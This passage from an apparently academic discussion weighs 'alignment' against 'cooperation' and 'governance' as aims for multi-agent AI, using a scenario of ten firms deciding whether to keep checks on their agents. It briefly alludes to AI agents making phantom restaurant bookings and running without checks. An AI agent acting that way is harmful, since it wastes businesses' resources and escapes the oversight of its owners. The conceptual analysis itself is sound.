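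Großmann also argues that alignment is not well defined, because human values conflict and change. Korinek and Balwit's incomplete ranking partly answers this, since a target can rule out some results without settling every disagreement. Großmann still considers alignment research useful for controlling risk, but warns that waiting for a complete solution could delay other measures already needed.

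### Alignment, cooperation or governance

Trivedi and colleagues would make cooperation the central aim instead of alignment. By "cooperation" they mean selecting good equilibria and avoiding bad ones, a process that can include competition between individuals. In their view, even a specification that includes values is not enough to prevent failures like the phantom restaurant bookings. They think researchers should therefore ask which arrangements can last when people and AI systems all adapt to one another, and how a society can choose good ones.

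Equilibrium selection applies only when a game has more than one equilibrium. If the ten firms choose only once, there is a single equilibrium, so people have to change the game instead. If the firms meet every month, there can be several equilibria, including one in which all of them keep their checks, and people then face the problem of selecting the right one.

The word "cooperation" can also mislead, because sellers who keep prices high are cooperating in the ordinary sense. Trivedi and colleagues avoid this by defining cooperation for the whole society, but they then need a standard for which equilibria are good, which means choosing again between total welfare, consent and the other targets. "Governance" usefully draws attention to who makes and enforces the rules, but a cartel can also have rules and punish members who break them.

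The main reason to keep the word "alignment" is that it prompts people to ask "with what?". Korinek and Balwit, Edelman and colleagues, and *Institutional AI* all extend the term to societies or institutions. McKinlay and colleagues, whom Großmann quotes, define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which already allows for repeated revision. The main reason to drop the word is that many people understand it as a property of a product, so a company that buys an "aligned" agent may assume that it is safe to use among any number of other agents.

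"Alignment" is most useful for describing how well a result matches a stated target, while "cooperation" and "governance" are most useful for describing ways to reach it. If a regulator told the ten owners that their firms were misaligned by the standard of total welfare, the owners could check that claim. Telling them only to cooperate would leave open whether the firm that gains 15 may run unchecked.
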